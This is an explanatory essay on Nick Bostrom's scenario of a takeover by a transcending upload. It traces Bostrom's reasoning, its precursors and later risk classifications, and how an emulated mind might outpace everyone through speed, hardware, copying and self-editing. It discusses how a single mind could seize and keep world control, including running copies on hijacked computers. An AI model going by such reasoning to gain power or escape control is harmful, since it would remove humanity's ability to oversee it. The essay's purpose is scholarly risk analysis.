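# Takeover by a transcending upload as an existential risk

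## What did Bostrom mean by a take-over by a transcending upload?

A take-over by a transcending upload is a hypothetical catastrophe in which a computer copy of one person's mind makes itself more and more intelligent, until it can decide the future for everyone else. Nick Bostrom named the scenario in *Existential Risks* (2002), a catalogue of ways humanity could die out or lose most of what it might have become. The scenario takes up two short paragraphs of the paper. Nobody has ever uploaded a human mind, so its plausibility depends on the reasoning in those paragraphs, which draws on several ideas that a newcomer needs first.

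### Uploads and whole brain emulation

Whole brain emulation means scanning a brain and running a computer model of it detailed enough to reproduce its thinking and behaviour. An upload is a particular person's mind run in this way.

Uploading requires a different kind of knowledge than ordinary AI research does. Robin Hanson, who had spent nine years in AI research, compared it to porting software in his essay *If Uploads Come First* (1994). A programmer can move a program to a new machine without understanding how it works, provided they understand the language it is written in. In the brain's case, the "language" is the behaviour of small units, which could be synapses, cells, or clusters of cells. Researchers would need a good enough model of how each kind of unit changes state when its neighbours act on it, but they would not need to know what makes the person clever or kind. They would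 then take a brain apart, record every unit with its state and connections, and run the whole model on a computer. If the unit models are good enough, the whole model responds to a given input with the same sort of output as the original brain.

In *After Life* (1989), the roboticist Hans Moravec also described uploading, from the patient's side. The patient stays awake while a robot surgeon lays a hand full of microscopic instruments on the surface of the brain. The surgeon scans the top layer, writes a program that models it, and tunes the program until its signals match those of the tissue. The patient holds a button that switches the simulation in and the living cells out, and can press and release it until satisfied that nothing changes. The surgeon then makes the switch permanent, removes the tissue and moves down to the next layer. When the skull is empty, the person is running on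 the computer. This is a thought experiment, and it is persuasive in large part because no single layer seems to be the one where the person ends.

Once a mind is a program, its owner can do things to it that nobody can do to a brain. In Moravec's description, the machine has a speed control that lets the upload think a thousand times faster than before. The upload can also copy itself into other machines and edit itself. He expected it first to delay the onset of boredom, since the world would otherwise seem unbearably slow at that speed, and then to enlarge its short-term and long-term memories. These three abilities make an upload a possible threat to people who lack them. Copying also makes it unclear what counts as one upload. Later discussions call the copies descended from a single upload a copy clan, and its members might act together as one party or might quarrel.

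Hanson noted that some people will doubt whether a brain model feels anything. He answered that it must at least act as if it does, because it acts like the original. This doubt hardly affects the question of who ends up in power, since an upload without inner experience would compete just as hard, but it matters a good deal for how good the resulting world would be.

Such a mind might gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead in technology or capability large enough to let its holder dominate the world. If it used that advantage to take control, it could form a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. If it declined to use the advantage, no singleton would form. The phrase "decisive strategic advantage" comes from Bostrom's later writing, but "singleton" already appears in the appendix of the 2002 paper, where Bostrom stressed that a singleton can contain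 a great variety of independent groups and people. His examples were a democratic world government and a friendly superintelligence. A lone upload that seized and kept control would also be a singleton, but a much less attractive one.

### Existential risk and its four classes

Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect (personal, local or global) and how badly (endurable or terminal). For example, a stolen car is personal and endurable, while genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is both global and terminal. He defined it as a risk whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

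Under that definition, a takeover by an upload is an existential catastrophe only if it is permanent. Bostrom classed a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years as endurable, however horrible, because humanity could recover from it. By the same standard, an upload that ruled the world for a decade and then fell would not have been an existential catastrophe.

Under the definition, risk also depends on what people know at the time. Some people who worked on the first atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know it could not have, but Bostrom counted the test as an existential risk because nobody could rule out the disaster with what was known then. A take-over by an upload can therefore belong on the list even if it later turns out that minds cannot run on computers, or cannot improve themselves in the way the scenario requires.

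He then divided existential risks into four classes by the kind of ending they lead to, three of which refer to posthumanity. He used "posthumans" to mean beings with much greater mental and physical capacities and much longer lives than present humans. Bostrom assumed that reaching such a state is part of humanity's potential, so his scheme counts a world that stays human forever as a failure.

| Class | What happens | The example he listed first |
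|---|---|---|
| Bangs | Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, whether by accident or on purpose | Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology |
| Crunches | Human life continues in some form, but something permanently stops it from developing into posthumanity | Resource depletion or ecological destruction |
| Shrieks | Some form of posthumanity arrives, but it is an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable | Take-over by a transcending upload |
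| Whimpers | A posthuman civilisation arises and then gradually, irrevocably loses almost everything we value | Evolution erodes our potential or our core values |

Bostrom acknowledged two sources for the four names. Two of the names come from T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men", in which the world ends "Not with a bang but a whimper". All four appear in the title of *Bangs, Crunches, Whimpers, and Shrieks*, a 1995 book about general relativity by the philosopher John Earman.

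Bostrom also discussed uploads among the whimpers. In the appendix he pointed out that uploads and machine intelligences can reproduce almost instantly, so natural selection among them could run very fast. Minds that spend effort on things we care about but that bring no competitive gain would lose ground to minds that do not. He thought the only escape might be a singleton that offsets this disadvantage, for instance by taxing the minds that put all their effort into competing. A takeover by one upload would also produce a singleton, so whether a singleton is a danger or a remedy in Bostrom's account depends on its goals.

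### The scenario step by step

Bostrom began his passage on the transcending upload by supposing that uploads come before human-level artificial intelligence. He did not argue for this order there. He needed it because a human-level AI might otherwise start the same process of self-improvement first, which would be a different scenario.

Next he explained what uploading achieves. A successful process, he wrote, would preserve the original mind's "memories, skills, values, and consciousness". This reads as a statement of what counts as success, and much follows from it. Hanson had already described near misses: brain models that get some important detail wrong, such as the way hormones regulate emotion, and that would probably go mad or attempt suicide. Bostrom's scenario leaves those failures out. His upload is a faithful copy, and it still wants whatever the person wanted before the scan.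 The danger he described is therefore selfishness, and an ordinary selfish human being, accurately copied, is enough to produce it. (Values that survive the copying might still change during the later self-improvement, a possibility the passage does not raise.)

The third step is enhancement. Bostrom stated without qualification that uploading a mind will make its intelligence much easier to enhance, whether by running the mind faster, giving it more computing resources, or streamlining its architecture. He was more tentative about what comes after. "One could imagine", he wrote, that past a certain point, which he did not specify, the enhancement would become self-reinforcing. The improved upload works out how to make itself smarter, and the smarter version is better at designing its own successor. An upload that repeats this process until it far exceeds every other mind is a transcending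 upload.

The second explicit condition is that the runaway is sudden. If it is, one upload could reach superhuman intelligence while everybody else remains at a roughly human level. Suddenness here has to be relative to other people, because the leader's eventual intelligence matters less than whether others can start enhancing themselves before it is too late. A runaway that took thirty years would give rivals time to upload, enhance themselves and keep pace, and the result might be a world of many superhuman minds.

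Bostrom then argued, again with a hedge, that such superior intelligence "may well" bring correspondingly great power. For example, he said the upload could rapidly invent new technologies or perfect designs in nanotechnology. In 2002 "nanotechnology" suggested machines that build things atom by atom, and in particular self-replicating robots the size of bacteria, which he thought could destroy the biosphere in the wrong hands. He had put their deliberate misuse at the top of his list of bangs, so an upload that mastered nanotechnology first would hold the technology he ranked as the most likely cause of human extinction. He did not discuss how the upload would turn designs into finished machines, or who would control the computer it runs on until then.

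The third condition concerns the upload's motive. If the transcending upload is bent on keeping others from uploading, it might succeed, and the gap between it and everyone else would then be permanent, as the definition of existential risk requires. Otherwise, other people could follow by the same route, and the upload would have to stay ahead of them to keep its position.

The resulting posthuman world may reflect "one particular egoistical upload's preferences", which Bostrom said would be worse than worthless in the worst case. Even in better cases, the world may well realise only a tiny part of what was possible and desirable. Bostrom called the ending a shriek for this reason, a judgement that depends on some standard of what is desirable.

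The passage states three conditions, linked by "could", "may well" and "might": uploads come first, the runaway is sudden, and the upload wants to exclude others. It also assumes that the upload is selfish, without stating this as a condition. The word "egoistical" appears only at the end, and nothing earlier in the passage gives a reason to expect that the first mind to transcend will be selfish. Selfishness is also different from wanting to exclude others. A well-meaning upload might block further uploading because it feared what the next person would do, and then share out the future generously.

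The probability of the whole scenario is at most the probability that uploads come first, multiplied by the probability of a sudden runaway if they do, and so on for the remaining points. If the odds were even at each of the four points, the scenario would have one chance in sixteen, before allowing for the hedged steps in between. Those odds are only an illustration, since Bostrom gave no probability for any step or for the scenario as a whole.

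### Where he ranked it

Bostrom did, however, rank the take-over by an upload first among the shrieks, ahead of flawed superintelligence (a badly programmed machine takes over and carries out the faulty goals it was given), a repressive totalitarian world regime, and a catch-all entry for unforeseen risks. Later in the paper he said that he had tried to make the rankings in all four classes indicate the approximate relative probability of the risks. He had been more cautious when he introduced the first list, the bangs, offering the order as a basis for discussion rather than a firm assertion. He also wrote that the shriek scenarios appear to have "substantial probability", and that it would be misguided to put the chance of existential disaster from all causes below 25 per cent.

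Bostrom's 2002 ranking does not show that he feared uploads more than AI. It compares risks only within a class, and he split the risk from AI between two classes. A badly programmed superintelligence that kills everyone is a bang, and he ranked it fourth among the bangs. One that leaves behind an impoverished posthuman world is a shriek, the class in which the upload scenario comes first. The two AI risks together might outrank uploads, but he did not say. The ranking does suggest that he took seriously the possibility that uploads would arrive before human-level AI. If he had thought this very unlikely, a scenario that depends on it could hardly have come first. Elsewhere in the paper he even allowed that uploading might be the better route to superintelligence.

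In the third entry on the list, Bostrom imagined that a small group in control of the first superintelligence might choose its goals and so impose their own peculiar values on the posthuman world. This resembles the upload scenario, except that the rulers and the machine are separate, so the group has to get the superintelligence to do what they want, and may fail. A transcending upload doesn't have this problem at the outset, because the person with the ambitions is also the superior mind.

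### Precursors

In his account of uploading, Bostrom cited Hanson's essay, Ray Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, a paper by Ralph Merkle on the molecular repair of the brain, and the *Transhumanist FAQ*, which he helped write. He cited Moravec and the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge elsewhere in the paper, mainly on superintelligence. Moravec, Hanson and Vinge had already described large parts of the scenario, but not the take-over by a single upload.

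The oldest version is in Moravec's *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), where a surgeon replaces clumps of about 100 neurons at a time and the finished upload can already speed itself up, copy itself and rewrite its own program. Moravec introduced the idea as a possibility "for the egomaniacs among us", meaning people who would not accept being outclassed by their machines. Unlike Bostrom's egoistical upload, however, Moravec's uploads gradually lose their individuality. They swap memories and skills because other people's are so often better than their own, and eventually form a vast community mind. The 1989 version ends in much the same way. Moravec imagined an upload that improves itself without limit, but did not consider that it might set out to conquer others.

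The opening condition, that uploads arrive before human-level AI, is Hanson's starting point and the title of his paper. He thought it plausible because copying a brain might not require anyone to understand it. In the world he foresaw, an uploaded contract lawyer who thinks a copy's life worth living at a low wage keeps making copies until wages fall to that level, and a large share of all contract lawyers may then be copies of her. He also saw that the first uploads could take most of the gains. If making an upload from a brain is very expensive compared with copying one, or if computers are so cheap that the earliest uploads run very fast, billions of copies of the first few dozen people might fill almost every job. He argued that delaying uploads would make this inequality worse, because computers would keep getting cheaper. But the uploads would be dominating a labour market, in which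 they still take out loans and repay them.

Hanson also considered whether uploads might take over by force, and he was not much worried. He pointed out that short people could in principle rise up tonight and kill all the tall people. They don't, partly because some of their best friends are tall, and partly because another group, such as blond people, might be killed next. He concluded that the way to keep the peace was to let uploads live, work and trade with everyone else. The argument is good for a society of many uploads with ties to ordinary people and reasons to fear each other, but it is much less reassuring about a single mind that is far stronger than all the rest combined and has nobody to fear.

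The two men also disagreed about how soon an upload could be improved. In Hanson's scenario, engineers copy the brain into a computer without understanding its larger organisation, so uploads remain basically the same sort of people inside, with the same motives and abilities. He expected that to last until researchers learned enough to modify minds substantially, which Bostrom's scenario requires. Hanson wrote that the upload era would then be over and that it would be particularly hard to see further.

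The idea of runaway self-improvement comes from a different source, the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine able to surpass humans at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". Bostrom described the same loop with an upload in place of the machine. Vinge quoted Good in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, and listed four ways greater-than-human intelligence might arise: computers that "wake up", large computer networks that do the same, very intimate links between computers and their users, and biological improvement of the brain. He did not list uploading, but he argued at length for what he called intelligence amplification, which extends human minds instead of building new ones, and which he had hoped would prove safer.

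Vinge came away disappointed. He reported an unnamed informal reviewer's remark that intelligence amplification for individual humans "creates a rather sinister elite". Evolution, he wrote, has left people with a habit of treating competition as deadly, even though losers today can adopt the winners' tricks and join their enterprises. He suggested that a creature built from scratch "might possibly" be far more benign than one with that inheritance at its core. This was a conjecture, supported only by the appeal to evolutionary history, and he did not say what the elite would do with its position. Bostrom did not cite the remark and may not have had it in mind. In his scenario, the elite has only one member, who stops anyone else from joining.

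## Why would it count as an existential catastrophe if minds like ours survive?

Nobody has to die in the scenario Bostrom described. The biological population might live on in good health, and at least one mind on Earth would be far cleverer and longer-lived than any before it. If this is an existential catastrophe, it is because it meets the second half of his definition, a permanent and drastic loss of potential.

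An upload's rule might be permanent. Bostrom, in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), described why a singleton might last when earlier regimes did not. In the past, if one country adopted policies that stopped growth, other countries kept developing and eventually became strong enough to invade it or force it to reform. A singleton has no outside competitor, and new surveillance technology might also protect it from revolt. Bostrom was writing about world orders in general, but an upload would have a further advantage over any human ruler. Tyrannies have often ended or softened when the tyrant died, whereas an upload would not age and could keep backup copies of itself. It is hard to see what would end its rule, apart from a change in its own mind.

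### Why a shriek and not another class

A bang requires that intelligent life from Earth go extinct, and the upload is itself intelligent life from Earth. Read literally, the definition excludes this scenario even if the upload kills every biological human, because one mind with human memories and values still exists. But Bostrom classed as a bang the case of a badly programmed superintelligence that turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device to solve a mathematical problem. Something intelligent survives there too, and he did not explain the difference. Perhaps a giant calculator is not "life" in the sense he cared about, while a copy that keeps a person's consciousness is. If so, an upload with no inner experience would not count as life either, and the result would be a bang if it killed everyone.

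The boundary with crunches is less obvious. In a crunch, human life continues but never develops into posthumanity, which is what happens here to everyone except the upload. The scenario falls outside this class only because one mind has become posthuman. Bostrom sorted world governments in the same way, classing a fundamentalist government that permanently halts technological progress as a crunch and an intolerant government that rules a posthuman world as a shriek.

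In a footnote, Bostrom considered a badly programmed superintelligence that decides to hold humanity back indefinitely. He wrote that this would avoid being a shriek only if the superintelligence were so limited that it "wouldn't itself count as some form of posthumanity". (He used the word "whimper", but the note is attached to the list of crunches and makes sense only as a remark about them.) A transcending upload would almost certainly count as a form of posthumanity, since it began as a person and has gained the capacities and lifespan that make someone posthuman. However, another footnote defines posthumanity as "a society of technologically highly enhanced beings", and one upload is not a society. Either Bostrom was using the word loosely, or the upload has to copy itself before its world strictly qualifies as posthumanity.

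In a whimper, the loss is slow, and in the main example evolutionary competition causes it without anybody intending it. In the upload scenario, somebody chooses the loss, and most of it happens as soon as the takeover succeeds. If an upload ruled generously for a thousand years and then slowly stopped caring about anyone else, that would be an intermediate case, much more like a whimper.

### What the three named shrieks share

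In all three of the named shrieks (the upload, flawed superintelligence and a repressive world regime), one agency that nobody can dislodge controls a world with posthuman technology and pursues only a small part of what would be worth having. The ruler has ample means to do better, but the problem is its goals, so making it more intelligent would not help. A flawed superintelligence, for example, would pursue its faulty goals more thoroughly.

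The bad goals have different origins, and this affects what could prevent the disaster. A flawed superintelligence has bad goals because of a programming mistake. Its programmers did not want the result, and better engineering would have averted it. A repressive regime gets its goals from people's mistaken religious or ethical convictions. These people may be sincere, and there is some hope of changing their minds before the regime is secure.

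If a small group sets the goals of the first superintelligence, the regime has that group's values. Bostrom wrote explicitly that whether this case counts as a shriek depends on what those values are. Researchers now study the possibility of a small group setting these goals as a danger in its own right.

The upload's goals, by contrast, belong to a particular person, who acquired them from genes, upbringing and experience long before there was any prospect of ruling the world. No one designed them for that purpose or made a mistake in specifying them. Technical success would prevent the flawed-superintelligence shriek, but this one already assumes it, and a more faithful copy of a selfish person is still selfish. Anyone trying to prevent this shriek would have to consider whose brain to scan first, or how to stop any single upload from getting so far ahead.

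The condition Bostrom attached to the small group must also apply to the upload. If the first mind to transcend were generous, calling its takeover an existential catastrophe would require a new argument.

### The difficulty with "desirable"

Bostrom acknowledged that defining shrieks raises a problem that his other classes largely avoid. The definition depends on what is desirable, and "[u]nless we know what is 'desirable', we cannot tell which scenarios are shrieks." He thought some scenarios, including his three examples, would qualify on most reasonable interpretations.

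He also gave an example in which the answer depends on the interpretation. Many people strongly want to become posthuman themselves. If a posthuman future is desirable in large part because it includes as many as possible of those alive today, then even a perfectly smooth transition eighty years from now would be a major existential risk, because almost everyone now living would have died before it came. The exceptions would be people saved by life extension or by cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them later. In a footnote he added that, on this view, the 150,000 deaths each day are already part of a possible shriek. He called the underlying question profound and did not try to settle it.

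The same disagreement affects how people judge an upload. Someone who gives great weight to people now alive might prefer a quick takeover, if the upload then lets everyone follow, over a careful, lawful process that takes a century. Someone who thinks mainly about the next billion years would consider a century's delay trivial and worry far more about a small chance that the upload turns out badly.

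### Three endings

Suppose the first upload improves herself until she can stop any army, laboratory or government on Earth. She takes control without killing anyone. The three endings are the same up to this point.

In the first, she uses her power to keep anyone else from seizing it. She opens uploading to everyone who wants it and hands most decisions to an elected world assembly under rules she cannot change alone. Intelligent life has not died out and its potential is intact, so neither half of the definition applies. There was an existential risk for a time, because nobody else could know what she would do. But the bad outcome did not occur, and the takeover alone does not make this world a shriek.

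A ruler like her might even be needed to prevent the evolutionary whimper, in which minds that only compete crowd out "hobbyists". Bostrom uses that name for minds that spend some of their resources on unproductive things they value. If the law protects everyone's property almost perfectly, hobbyists keep what they own, but it becomes an ever smaller share of the total. Without such protection, they may die out.

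The tax that Bostrom suggested as a remedy needs a singleton because any society that refused to levy it would eventually outcompete the rest. He offered this argument as a suggestive narrative, not a rigorous proof. If he is right, the generous upload should limit how much power she gives away. If she left thousands of independent uploads to compete without a common authority, she could avoid a shriek but bring about a whimper.

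In the second ending, she forbids all further uploading. Everyone else stays on a comfortable Earth with good food and medicine, and dies at the usual age. She sends copies of herself to the stars, where they pursue the baroque music and mountaineering she has always loved. She isn't cruel, and the people on Earth may be happier than people are today. This is still the clearest case of a shriek, because the outcome is judged against what the future could have held, and nearly all of that is lost.

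Whether this takeover counts as an existential catastrophe depends on what is valuable. It isn't clear that much has been lost if only total happiness counts and the upload's trillions of copies are blissful, but the loss is enormous if variety or the fulfilment of other people's hopes matters. Bostrom seems to favour the second kind of view when he uses the phrase "an extremely narrow band", though he did not argue for it.

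He came closer to doing so in a talk at the 2006 Singularity Summit, where he said that a takeover by a transcending upload would perhaps preserve one little element of humanity, "but it should have been all of us rather than just one" (Bostrom 2007, *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed*). This complaint differs from the one in the 2002 paper, where the upload was an egoist. On this account, even a modest and kind upload could do wrong by leaving everyone else behind. The second ending fails by that standard even if the copies are blissful.

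In the third ending, she enjoys other people's suffering and uses her technology to keep them alive for it. This is the worst case Bostrom mentioned, a world that is "worse than worthless". Classing it as a shriek does not convey how bad it is, because a shriek is defined as a shortfall from what was possible, and the class also includes worlds in which people merely have much less than they might have had. Extinction might well be better than the third ending, even though a bang sounds graver than a shriek. Bostrom noted that his definition of bangs assumes that being alive is not worse than being dead, an assumption that fails for her victims.

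### What became of the label

The upload scenario was still one of three named shrieks in the talk, but it had moved from first to last. The move may mean nothing, since Bostrom described his choice of examples as to some extent arbitrary. *The Future of Humanity* repeats the definition of existential risk but not the four classes or the takeover by an upload. Its chief examples of dangerous technology are engineered viruses, nanotechnology and superintelligent machines. Bostrom discusses uploads later, when he considers what might become of humanity if it avoids disaster, and warns that unlimited copying could quickly make them poor. The essay is a few pages long, so the omission is weak evidence that he had changed his mind. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he treated whole brain emulation as one of several routes to superintelligence, and considered more generally how the first superintelligence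 might gain a decisive strategic advantage.

By then, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he had replaced the four names with human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. The dividing line moved from posthumanity to technological maturity, meaning roughly that a civilisation has come close to the greatest productivity and control over nature it could ever achieve. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches maturity. In flawed realisation, it reaches maturity, but in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed. In subsequent ruination, it reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them.

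A transcending upload's world would normally be a flawed realisation of the subtype Bostrom called unconsummated, in which a civilisation has mature technology but makes so little good use of it that most of the possible value never appears. The new scheme also separates cases that the old one grouped together. If the upload became superhuman and then stopped all further research, perhaps to deny a future rival any tools, the outcome would now be classed as permanent stagnation. Under the 2002 scheme it would still have been a shriek, because the upload itself is posthuman.

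In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) instead classified existential catastrophes by what gets locked in: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a terrible form "with little or no value". This definition does not depend on what kind of mind is in charge, so an upload's tyranny can qualify.

| Ending | Bostrom's 2002 classes | Bostrom's 2013 classes | Ord's categories |
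|---|---|---|---|
| The upload shares power | No catastrophe | No catastrophe | No catastrophe |
| She keeps the future for herself | Shriek | Flawed realisation, or permanent stagnation if she halts technology | Unrecoverable dystopia, if what remains has little or no value |
| She is cruel | Shriek | Flawed realisation, or permanent stagnation if she halts technology | Unrecoverable dystopia |

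The second ending least clearly counts as an existential catastrophe under Ord's scheme. People live comfortably on Earth, and contented copies live among the stars. That does not look much like a world of little or no value, unless one compares it with what the future could have been. "Dystopia" suggests misery, so the word fits the third ending much better.

Ord also divided dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. According to a summary on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, a dystopia is undesired if nobody wants it, enforced if some do, and desired if most or all do. An upload's rule looks like an enforced dystopia, since she wants it and her subjects do not. But she can copy herself until copies who approve of her rule outnumber everyone else. It would then count as a desired dystopia, although nothing has improved for her subjects. The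 classification works better if it is based on what the people alive before the takeover would have wanted.

*Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) sorts several dozen scenarios, partly by how advanced the AI is when disaster strikes. Takeover by an upload is not among them, in large part because the paper counts only human extinction or the end of civilisation as a catastrophe. It expressly sets aside lost potential and astronomical amounts of suffering, so neither the selfish upload nor the cruel one would qualify as long as civilisation survived.

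They did discuss uploads, mainly as a possible form of human-level AI in a world where superhuman AI is delayed or banned. They worried that uploads might be philosophical zombies, which behave like people but have no experiences. If so, and everybody uploaded, the world would seem delightful but nobody would be there to enjoy it. They thought this risk was low, and added that uploads might also differ slightly from their originals in experience, values or behaviour. In these cases the copy is flawed, whereas Bostrom's upload is an accurate copy.

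Turchin and Denkenberger borrowed the word "shriek" for an AI that leaves for space and forbids humans to build another AI or any space weapons. People would carry on much as they do now, but without a cosmic future. By Bostrom's 2002 definitions this looks like a crunch, since humans never become posthuman. It is a shriek only if the departing AI counts as a form of posthumanity, a question Bostrom raised in his footnote. A machine with no human origin is less plausibly posthuman than an upload.

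*Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, comes closer to the reasoning behind shrieks. Besides extinction, it lists human disempowerment as a catastrophe, but only if the future turns out substantially worse than it would have been under human control. Under this condition, a takeover by the generous upload would not count as a catastrophe. The condition also raises the question of whether humanity has lost control at all when the new ruler is, in memory and character, one of its members. This question does not arise in the same way for an AI built from scratch.

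## How could an uploaded mind become far more capable than everyone else?

A new upload is no cleverer than the person it came from. Bostrom's 2002 list of ways to enhance an upload covered speed, hardware and architecture but left out copying, which may matter as much as any of them. Kaj Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) lists more advantages, and counts anything that adds to a mind's general ability to achieve its goals, including allies and resources. By that measure, an upload could become very powerful without becoming much cleverer.

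### Running faster

A mind running at twice human speed gets two seconds of thinking for every second on the clock. Sotala pointed out that even a mind 10 per cent faster than its rivals gains more than a month every year. At 1,000 times human speed, an upload experiences about 2.7 years in a calendar day and gets eleven months of work done while a rival sleeps for eight hours.

Most projects involve more than thinking, however. According to *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's summary of one chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book, the writer Kevin Kelly thinks faster human thought would not speed up progress very much, because slower processes would soon hold it up. Amdahl's law, a formula for how much a program gains from extra processors, also applies here. Suppose thinking takes nine-tenths of a project's time and waiting for experiments and deliveries takes the rest. Thinking 1,000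 times faster would make the project slightly less than ten times faster, and no further increase in thinking speed could push it past ten. If waiting takes half the time, the limit is two. An upload would therefore gain most in mathematics, software and planning, and much less in nanotechnology, Bostrom's own example, where somebody has to build the designs and test them.

The first upload might not run much faster than a human brain. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical roadmap, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) expected early emulations to run close to real time. Most of the brain simulations they reviewed ran a hundred to a thousand times slower than biology, largely because researchers chose models big enough to fill their machines. One from 2006, with 22 million model neurons, needed 5,942 seconds to compute one second of activity. Its speed rose in proportion to the number of processors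 up to 4,096, but at 8,192 it began to lose time to overhead. Running an emulation 1,000 times faster would take at least 1,000 times the computing power, and the processors would also have to exchange signals 1,000 times faster.

### Adding hardware

How much computing power an upload needs depends on how much of the brain's detail matters for thought, which nobody knows. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap estimated the power needed at levels of detail ranging from whole brain regions to single molecules. AI Impacts (2015) selected the three levels that the workshop participants had thought most plausible. The table gives the roadmap's projections of when $1 million would buy enough power at each level, first on the trend for supercomputers and then on the slower trend for ordinary computers. These projections are now of historical interest. The earliest date, 2019, passed without a human emulation,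 which also needs scanning and modelling that nobody has achieved. The last column shows what one machine capable of 10²² operations per second could do at each level.

| What the model tracks | Operations per second for one mind in real time | Projected year for $1 million | What a 10²² machine could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals passing between neurons | 10¹⁸ | 2019 or 2042 | 10,000 minds in real time |
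| Electrical state of small parts of each neuron | 10²² | 2033 or 2068 | One mind in real time |
| About 100 chemicals in each small part | 10²⁵ | 2044 or 2087 | One mind at a thousandth of human speed |

The same machine could therefore run as many researchers as a small town has people, or a single person who needs a quarter of an hour of real time to experience one second. An upload's early advantage depends heavily on which row is right.

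How capable an uploaded mind could become also depends on the order in which the technologies arrive. If computers are powerful enough long before scanning and modelling are ready, far more hardware will be available than the first upload needs, a situation called hardware overhang. If computing power comes last, there will be barely enough to run the first upload. Sandberg and Bostrom identified computing power and money for large scanning facilities as the most likely constraints on emulation, which is evidence against a large overhang.

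An upload might buy more hardware or steal it. Sotala estimated that a digital mind no better at hacking than the best malware writers of his day could run 12,000 copies on hijacked personal computers, once those computers were a hundred times more powerful. But he assumed that each mind needs only 10¹³ operations per second, a hundred-thousandth of the lowest figure in the table. At that lowest figure, the whole network would run a single upload at about an eighth of human speed, and slow connections between the machines would reduce that further. The estimate therefore gives reason to worry about a compact AI built from scratch, but little reason to worry about an upload.

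Extra processors make a faithful emulation run faster, but they don't enlarge the mind, because its neurons and connections are fixed. Sotala suggested that more parallel computing might act like a larger working memory, letting a mind follow several trains of thought at once. He noted that brain size correlates with intelligence among rats, among humans and across species. But to enlarge an emulated brain, someone has to edit it, which means adding neurons and knowing how to connect them.

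### Making copies

A person takes two or three decades to become productive, but a copy of a skilled upload can start work as soon as there is hardware to run it. If one copy spends a subjective year learning chip design, the project can duplicate it to make a thousand chip designers. The project can also save a copy while it is rested and motivated, run it until it tires, delete it and start again from the saved version. Sotala took this idea from Carl Shulman, who has written on how uploads might organise themselves. The restarted copy remembers nothing of the previous shift, so the method is much better suited to jobs that don't require that memory.

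Copies also share the original's gaps and blind spots, at least at first, so a thousand of them may all miss the same mistake. They also may not work together. Sotala cited the economist Mancur Olson's finding that large groups of self-interested people struggle to cooperate even for a common goal, because each is tempted to leave the effort to the others. Copies that each want to survive could have the same trouble. But if the original person sincerely believed that being deleted is acceptable as long as other copies live on, the copies might make large sacrifices for one another and act almost like a single agent.

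With a fixed amount of hardware, running more copies of an upload means running each one more slowly. A project that could run 10,000 emulations in real time could instead run 10 copies at 1,000 times human speed, or 1,000 copies at 10 times. Both give 10,000 days of thinking per calendar day, or about 27 years. For work that is purely thinking, the few fast copies always finish at least as soon as the many slow ones. If a proof takes one mind ten years of continuous thought, a fast copy would finish it in under four days and a slow one in a year. If the work is 1,000 separate questions that take ten days each, both arrangements finish in a day, because each fast copy can answer a hundred questions in turn.

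A larger group of slower copies does better when each copy has to keep a different job in mind, or when extra speed takes more computing power than assumed here. Extra speed is likely to take more at very high speeds because of delays between processors, so a real project would probably run more copies at a lower speed.

### Why faster is not cleverer

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes three kinds of advantage. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing system. Speeding up an upload or making many copies of it does not produce a mind that can understand something its original could never have understood. *Superintelligence 5*, from a reading group, summarises the third kind, quality superintelligence, as one that can do intellectual work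 that humans in practice cannot do at all.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, also distinguished speed from intelligence, assuming that a faster mind with no other relevant change is no more intelligent. His standard for superintelligence was a mind at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse, and a mouse's mind running a thousand times faster presumably still could not learn to read.

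An upload may not need greater intelligence to be dangerous. Sotala observed that humans have built better technology and better ways of organising themselves while the core of the brain stayed the same. An upload with an ordinary mind that lived a thousand subjective years for each calendar year could advance very far by the same means. It would not strictly be a transcending upload, because it would not exceed others in intelligence, but people might find it just as hard to resist.

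### Editing the emulated brain

To become cleverer, the upload has to change how it thinks. The modest proposals imitate existing treatments. Software could reproduce the effects of a drug or an operation on the emulated neurons, or remove the effects of boredom and fatigue. More ambitiously, an upload could give itself new mental equipment. Sotala described a "codic cortex", an idea of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, which would perceive computer code much as the visual cortex perceives objects. We see a blue thing as blue under yellow light or red, and a mind with this faculty would see at once that two differently written programs do the same job. (Edits might also change what the upload wants, which is a separate danger.)

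Better algorithms have sometimes brought enormous gains. Between 1988 and 2003, performance on one production-planning problem improved by a factor of 43 million, with hardware contributing a factor of about 1,000 and algorithms about 43,000. An upload might find similar improvements in the program that runs its neurons, and Sandberg and Bostrom thought shortcuts there might drastically reduce the computing power needed. The upload could then run faster or in more copies, but its thoughts would be the same as before.

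Improving the quality of an upload's thinking is harder, because engineers can copy a brain without understanding it, which is also why uploading seems feasible. Sandberg and Bostrom thought it "entirely possible" to have full knowledge of the brain's components and their interactions without any insight into how these produce intelligence. An upload could then read every number in its own brain without knowing which ones to change. Designers of an AI built from scratch can make it easy to understand and modify, and it may even be able to read its own design documents.

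How serious this obstacle is depends on whether a short theory can explain intelligence, as relativity explains gravity. If so, an upload with a thousand years to think might find the theory and redesign itself. If intelligence is instead a collection of special tricks, each improvement would be a small discovery and progress would be slow.

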